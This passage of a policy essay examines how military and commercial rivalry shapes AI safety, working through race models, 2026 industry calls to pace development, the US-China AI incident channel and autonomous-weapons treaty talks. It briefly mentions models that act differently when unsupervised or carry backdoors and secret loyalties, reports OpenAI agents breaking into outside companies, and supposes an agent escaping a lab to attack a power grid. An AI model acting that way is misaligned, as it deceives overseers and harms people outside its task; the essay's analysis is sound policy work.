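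The Pentagon checked Claude more closely than most customers would. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret clearance. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new model before operational use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests, according to Judge Lin's order. Such independent testing could catch faults that a developer missed or chose to ignore.

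How much testing catches depends on what the testers look for and how long they have. Four days is very little time to test a new Gemini model, unless the Pentagon started before the model's release. A model can be secure against hackers and answer every test question well, yet behave differently when it has a chance to act without supervision. Ordinary reliability tests may not reveal this problem, which is studied in research on controlling AI.

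Military and civilian interests overlap most in detecting hidden behaviour in AI models. Michael warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Better ways of finding them would protect the armed forces from sabotage, and could also expose a model that was deceiving its developer or had the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. Since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its rivals in this respect, replacing it with another company's model does not solve the problem.

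## A model of rivals who trade safety for speed

President Trump put speed ahead of caution when he scrapped the planned safety review of new AI models for fear of helping China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this kind of choice mathematically. In its model, several teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper assumes, without trying to prove it, that a careless winner may cause a disaster, and calculates how careless the winner will be.

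### The rules of the race

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI |
| µ | The highest capability a team can have (the lowest is 0) |
| s | The level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 to 1 |
| D | The leader's capability minus that of the second-best team |

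Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level s. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never get to switch their systems on.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

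Safety and capability are measured in the same units, so a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from one extra point of capability. If µ is 10, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

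### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader's safety level then follows in five steps.

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − D.
2. If the second team does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − D. That is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
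4. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D. This simplifies to s ≤ D/e.
5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team gains nothing by trying to win.

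If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The second team now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will take any chance of winning, however dangerous. The leader has to cut its precautions until the other team couldn't overtake it even by taking none. The same team wins with the same skill in both cases, so the extra 30 percentage points of risk come entirely from how much the two sides fear losing to each other.

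### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone's capability is known. They compare three situations: no team knows even its own capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for some sample values.

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
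|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

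Surprisingly, knowledge can be dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway, so it stays fairly cautious. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead. But the last row of the table shows that when enmity is low and skill matters less, everyone is safer if all teams know everything than if each knows only its own capability.

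In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores for each new model, so rivals know much more about one another than they did in 2013.

### What military rivalry would change

Militarisation would most plausibly raise enmity, because losing to a military opponent is worse than losing customers. The United States would presumably mind much less if Britain built the first very powerful AI than if China did. In this model, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

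A state could widen its lead by spending more or by denying a rival advanced chips, but the rival's spies could close the gap by stealing the leader's work.

Military interest might also change the number of teams, by leading more countries to start their own programmes or one government to merge its companies into a national project. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers because fewer competitors remain. But a national project would probably be more closely tied to the armed forces. If µ is 2, enmity is 0.5 and everyone knows everything, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 45 to 23 per cent. If the merger also doubles enmity to 1, the risk falls only to 42 per cent.

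Armed forces keep their capabilities secret, and in the model this secrecy often lowers the risk. In practice, though, governments guess at their rivals' capabilities, and a frightened government may overestimate them. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

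Military rivalry has the least obvious effect on µ, which depends mostly on the technology. The model gives a clear reason to think rivalry makes developers less careful through enmity, but it can't show by how much. Nobody has measured the enmity between two governments on the model's scale, or worked out how many months of testing equal a lead of 0.3.

### Races that depend on luck

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a quantity they call decisiveness, written m. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

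exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

When m is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65 per cent chance of winning when m is 6 and a 99 per cent chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, as in the original model.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners then increases the chance of victory more. Decisiveness also affects whether information adds to the danger. Governments that learn about each other's progress may relax if they find they are far apart, or hurry if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, which in one of their examples means an m above about 6. Whether the US and China would be safer knowing more about each other's AI therefore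 depends partly on how predictable AI research is.

The race becomes more dangerous in another version of the model, where the losing state also tests its technology along the way and its carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the whole loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both are less careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, which are less convincing than the mathematics. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers see this as a race driven by a false belief about a rival. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it did most of its building after it knew it was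 ahead. The buildup also doesn't show that the United States built its missiles carelessly.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. In their model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, contrary to the rule that a bigger lead allows more safety. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on a dangerous version of the technology because it would probably lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can win without gambling, and the risk falls. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't gamble because it would gain too little.

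Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new weapon has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and two rivals both consider it too dangerous to use. If engineers reduce the chance to 15 per cent and both rivals then deploy the weapon, a disaster is more likely than when neither used it. The overall risk falls again once the weapon is safe enough, so safety research can still help, but it may not make up for intense rivalry.

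### Whether states are in a race at all

All of these models assume that a race exists. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 article, that military AI competition was not an arms race in the ordinary sense, where rivals rapidly increase their military spending in response to each other. Spending on military AI, he wrote, was far too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. He still worried that governments that believed they were in a race would skimp on testing, so he objected more to the label than to the idea of a trade-off between safety and speed.

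Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys experts about AI, made a different objection in Time magazine in 2023. She compared AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far bank. They can all reach it by walking carefully, but if one runs, the ice may break under everyone. In an ordinary arms race the fastest side wins something, whereas on the ice even a selfish person might do best to go slowly.

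There is also evidence that China isn't trying to be first to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models openly, all of which they thought unlikely in a real race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was racing. They thought the United States wasn't racing consistently either, since it had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

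This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a government with a secret programme would also say little in public. The model can apply to companies as well as states, because Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to release better models whatever their governments do. If only the companies are racing, military rivalry matters less as a cause of the race, but it can still stop governments from slowing the companies down.

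Talk of a race could also create one, because Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to compete if American leaders keep announcing that they intend to win.

### Whether the winner takes everything

Enmity is high mainly because each side fears what the winner could do. Many people who favour racing expect that the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. AGI means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking.

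Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate. It might need a system many generations better than its rival's, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Spies could steal the finished model, and companies can train their own systems on answers from a competitor's. A desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If AI improved very quickly by doing its own research, one country might get far enough ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate.

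If they are right, coming second is less terrible than governments fear, so enmity should be lower. But governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that the winner takes everything would have the same effect on their precautions as a true one.

Armstrong and colleagues also treat the danger as a single event that ends once the winner's AI works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people could misuse an AI that obeys them, or lose control of a later version. The danger could therefore continue even after someone wins the race safely.

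The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. This is too simple for military AI, because armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable equipment.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing starts from the premise that AI could be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He said the country could give up part of that lead to make its AI safe at the most dangerous stage, then use its strong position to set safety rules for other countries.

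The formula D/e supports part of this. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 allows complete safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 40 per cent to zero. The argument is stronger if the rival would be less careful. If an American AI had a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a Chinese one had a 60 per cent chance, an American victory would make everyone safer, including people in China.

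Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and such models could do some of the safety research themselves. Slowing down might therefore delay ways to control AI as well as the danger from it. Powerful AI that works could also cure diseases and make people richer, and slowing down would delay those benefits too.

The benefit of a lead depends on how a country gets it and what it does with it. Better researchers and more computing power increase the lead, D, without any loss of safety, but skipping tests to get ahead means taking the risk that the lead was supposed to prevent. The rival will also react. If an American effort raises the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but frightens China enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Both governments can also end up racing for the sake of safety because each has convinced itself that it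 is the careful one.

A lead helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would prioritize safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

In reply to the point about research, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing is also of little use if the pressure to keep up prevents a developer from stopping when a test goes badly. Even if the need for capable models is a good reason to keep developing AI, it doesn't justify developing it faster.

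### The case for restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument with a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change them in three steps. The table gives one country's payoff for each outcome.

| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
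| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has large benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The last row is a stag hunt, in which holding back is best as long as the other country does the same.

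The third change matters most. In the second row, racing is still better whatever the rival does. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A country has a positive reason to hold back only in the last row, so the argument depends heavily on how much the two countries could gain by cooperating.

Even then, each country has to trust the other somewhat. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. That figure is only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers just to show the order of the outcomes. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since one country's choice affects the other's.

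Threats might create some of the missing trust. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another by being ready to sabotage any project that seems about to produce superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but might also start a war. If cyberattacks stopped working against well-protected data centres, a state could carry out its threat only with missiles.

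In the earlier example of a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 makes the race worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the second team. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. An agreement could therefore work only if inspectors could detect cheating.

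At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from either the race or the agreement, so it has no reason to sign unless the leader offers it something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When the rewards for coming first are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range.

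## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

Rivals who would all be safer going slowly still need a way to check that nobody is cheating. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help create one. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives the number as 1,324 and mentions Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

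The employees wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI supported the idea as a company, saying in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

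The letter appeared about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta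 did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

The companies gave up very little by offering this support. An outside evaluator may discover that a model is dangerous, but letting one in doesn't by itself slow development. The two steps that would have slowed development depended on other companies and governments.

### Replies that appealed to rivalry

Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, called AI a race the United States could not lose. He also thought winning it was probably among the country's most important tasks, militarily and economically, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a summary of his remarks to Politico in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that an AI system could escape control at the Pentagon as easily as anywhere else.

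Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a fair objection to the United States stopping alone, but Amodei had proposed cooperation between governments. Senator Bernie Sanders was closer to the position Stanley criticized. He introduced a bill the same day to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, though he also wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports both positions, along with President Trump's view that opposition to AI was a "SICK conspiracy" and that American restrictions would help China.

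Trump gave more than one reason for his opposition. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. He also told a Fox News correspondent that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) quotes both remarks in *Bessent*. The second reason is economic and would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

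China's government talked more about safety than Trump did, but it did not offer to slow down in its public statements around the two autumn summits. Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI security, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation that might hold AI back. Xi's position also suited China because it was behind the United States in AI, and coordination might give it information about American models and weaken the case for restricting its access to chips.

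### What developers said about pausing

When developers explained why they had paused or carried on, they mostly gave reasons other than military rivalry. They would presumably mention rivalry if it set the pace of AI development.

OpenAI paused because its agents had attacked outside companies. In *Path to Astra*, the company said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September after more trouble with its agents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. That condition did not depend on what competitors or foreign governments were doing. None of these accounts mentions officials pressing OpenAI to resume.

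In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, arguing that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. Those developers could include Chinese ones, but the argument would apply equally if every competitor were American. Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown for a different reason. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thought companies could make such decisions themselves.

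According to Willison, Amodei warned shortly before the July letter that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US". That fear is a reason to stay ahead, but he still called for a slowdown in September. Perhaps he wanted governments to cooperate because he didn't trust an authoritarian rival to slow down voluntarily.

These statements are useful but weak evidence. A company may talk about China to avoid regulation or about safety to win the public's trust, and few chief executives would say that they can't delay a model because they might lose customers to a competitor.

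### How much a few months matter to an army

A short delay matters much more to a company than to a military. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that openly available Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. It calls such a lead almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. A company whose model is seven months behind its competitors' can lose many of its customers.

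Meink's own plans fit this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*, he wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032 to fly with or replace crewed fighters, and thousands of one-way attack weapons for special forces to launch. Pausing the training of a chatbot for a month in 2026 would hardly affect either goal, because both depend more on factories, testing and budgets.

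Cyber operations are the main exception. The National Security Agency could use Mythos soon after Anthropic built it, without waiting for a new aircraft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In Infobae's Spanish-language report *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026), he calls the laboratories a shield and says there is no turning back. A government that believes this has a military reason to oppose even a brief slowdown.

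Commercial competition seems to set most of the pace of AI development. Stanley said as much when he described American companies' "commercial dominance" as something the Pentagon wanted to harness. Companies would still have hurried without the rivalry with China, but that rivalry seems to give the government another reason not to interfere. Its effect was clearest in May, when fear of helping China stopped the order for safety reviews.

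The appeal to rivalry is also odd. Trump says the United States is leading in AI "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. In the race models, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Yet neither man has proposed giving up any of this lead to improve safety. Perhaps they fear the lead is smaller than they say, since a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in AI models. They may also think losing would be so terrible that no lead is enough, or they may care more about the money.

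### Separating the two causes

Public statements can't show how much each kind of rivalry contributes to the pace of AI development. Cases where one kind of pressure changes and the other doesn't would help answer that.

| Event | Expected result if commercial rivalry sets the pace | Expected result if military rivalry sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| American companies agree to slow down together, but Chinese companies don't | The American companies release models less often | Officials press them to speed up again, or pay for faster work |
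| The US and China agree on military limits that each can check | Companies keep their release dates | Officials accept longer tests and later releases |
| A company finds a serious fault just before a release | Managers worry about what other companies will release | Managers or officials worry about what China will do |

What the third row describes probably happens already, but inside companies. Minutes of release meetings would show whose progress the managers discussed when they shortened a test. A court case might make such records public, as Anthropic's lawsuit did with its emails to the Pentagon. Data on who pays for training would also help. If armed forces began paying for a large share of the computing power behind frontier models, the case for a military cause would be much stronger.

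New chip restrictions may provide a partial test of whether fear of China drives American AI companies to hurry. In mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If this widens the American lead and American companies hurry as much as before, fear of China is probably not the reason. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because China might respond by working faster on its own chips.

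### Whether accidents make agreement easier

Military AI could also lower long-run risk by frightening governments. One contributor to the 2024 LessWrong discussion thought a bad military accident might persuade politicians to regulate AI. The argument depends on four things happening in sequence.

1. An accident happens that is serious enough to alarm governments but doesn't start a major war.
2. Leaders on both sides learn what happened and accept that AI was partly to blame.
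3. They decide that the same thing could hurt them, so that a limit on both sides is worth more than freedom for their own.
4. The limit they agree on also covers the more powerful AI that could cause a much larger disaster, or makes it easier to negotiate one that does.

Dangerous events have led to international agreements before. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications line between Washington and Moscow. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 led within five months to an international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

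Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects deadly AI mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him advising that we work out in advance how such errors could start or widen a war: "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price." His forecast supports the idea that governments learn from disasters, but it implies that they learn little from the smaller mistakes that precede them.

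The objection is that an accident can just as easily lead to secrecy and retaliation. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for more than two days, and acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. After American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military contacts and arms control talks with the United States. In 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and a hotline would be little use if the other side did the same.

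An error in a classified AI system may leave no sign that outsiders can see, unlike radiation, which crosses borders whether or not a government admits to a leak. The Pentagon still hasn't published its report on Minab, and the public learned about the false report on a Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN. Even the convention that followed Chernobyl lets states decide whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. Military accidents are therefore the ones other governments are least likely to hear about in time to learn from them.

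The accident would also have to be the right size to prompt an agreement. People might ignore a small one, and a large one might start the war that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A near miss that both governments know about would be the best warning, because it would frighten people without killing anyone.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023, and Xi appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to restrictions on technology exports, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's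 national security adviser, thinks the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later that year the two presidents still agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

Talks about an emergency channel resumed in May 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments. This somewhat supports the idea that frightening AI makes agreement easier, though Mythos came from a civilian company, and the fear was mostly about what it could do and had nothing to do with a military accident.

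Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session of a new AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. They contain three commitments:

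- a dialogue in which the countries exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI;
- another exchange by November 2026;
- a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Neither country agreed to slow development, limit a weapon or let anyone inspect its laboratories. The Arabic news site Arab48 pointed out that the White House didn't say which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require a message. In mid-November it was still not publicly known which agencies would run it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

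Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* have suggested which incidents the two governments might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country would likely prompt a message. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident has to be to warrant a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover events that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants anything that affects nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

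On 10 November Bessent described a wider agenda for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared testing methods could reduce the risks of both an AI takeover and an accidental clash if both countries used them. But each country might hold back its best tests, because a good test of what a model can do also reveals what to train it for.

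Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." This was a change of tone, since he had argued for months that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The next day, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but according to VOA, none of the written statements issued after the meeting mentioned it.

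The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal exchange promised for November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two governments had scheduled the exchange for the 27th, again alongside their trade talks. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

There is no good evidence that the ship incident contributed to any of this. CNN published the story a week before the channel was announced, but the governments had been discussing an emergency channel since May. Before the September summit, Bessent named two dangers they had discussed: out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The false report fits neither, because a person wrote it with a chatbot's help. Neither government's text on the channel mentions the ship.

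The channel might not have helped with the ship anyway. American officials would have had to warn China about an error they hadn't yet noticed, in an operation they were keeping secret from China. An ordinary military hotline would have been more useful, because Chinese officials could have used it to deny the accusation once they saw the Americans coming. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

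So far, alarming events in civilian AI have led the United States and China to agree to talk, but the two countries are still competing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most they can manage for now. He argues that China is reluctant to accept limits because it is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and believable admission might prevent China from treating the attack as an act of war.

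### A weapons treaty as practice

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who estimated the cost of a small lethal drone, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In 2020 he argued that people worried about such risks should support a treaty on autonomous weapons, partly as practice for governing more powerful AI. The treaty would require states to define a dangerous kind of AI, agree on how much human control is enough and find ways to check one another's compliance. States that can't do this for weapons many governments already find disturbing will probably struggle to do it for superintelligence, which each of them hopes to own.

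The argument is plausible for habits and institutions. Diplomats who have negotiated one AI treaty will know which definitions failed, and governments will have experts and offices ready for the next. States have also banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently.

But the practice may not transfer well. An army can make a piloted drone autonomous with a software update, which no inspector would see from outside. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and count. A limit on training might therefore be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons. If the weapons talks failed, governments could wrongly conclude that treaties can't control AI.

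A treaty's effect also depends on which countries join. Most of the world signed the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers could save lives in wars that don't involve them, but it would give Washington and Beijing no practice in limiting each other.

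The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. A group of government experts was due to present elements of a possible agreement to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The group's draft would ban weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the others. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

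The review conference could start negotiations, extend the expert talks or let them lapse. The result of the talks is not confirmed, so the best guide to them is the positions states brought. Support for action is broad. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia has long opposed a binding treaty. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

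The American position has also become less favourable to a ban. On 30 September, five days after the announcement of the incident channel, Hegseth said the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The command's officers and suppliers will have an interest in keeping autonomous weapons legal, so a ban will probably be harder to negotiate in five years than it is now. If the consensus talks fail, supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They would get an agreement sooner, but probably without the countries whose rivalry matters most.

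## Putting numbers on the effect

A campaign for a weapons treaty competes for money with many other ways of making war less dangerous. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, considered such options in 2022. Its researcher Christian Ruhl concluded that military AI belonged among catastrophic risks, but he didn't recommend funding a campaign for a ban.

### What Founders Pledge concluded

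Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, treats military AI mainly as a risk factor that could make a great-power war or a nuclear war more likely and artificial general intelligence more dangerous. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* gives the reasons: AI speeds up decisions, people trust its output too readily, and complicated systems are more prone to accidents that escalate. Military competition could also weaken AI safety in the long run.

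Ruhl argued for funding work on autonomous weapons because the problem was neglected as well as dangerous. The largest organisations in the field worked on humanitarian questions, and few people studied how the weapons might affect nuclear stability. He thought a formal ban was hard to achieve, so he favoured research and confidence-building measures, practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. He also preferred to begin with the few states most likely to use the weapons.

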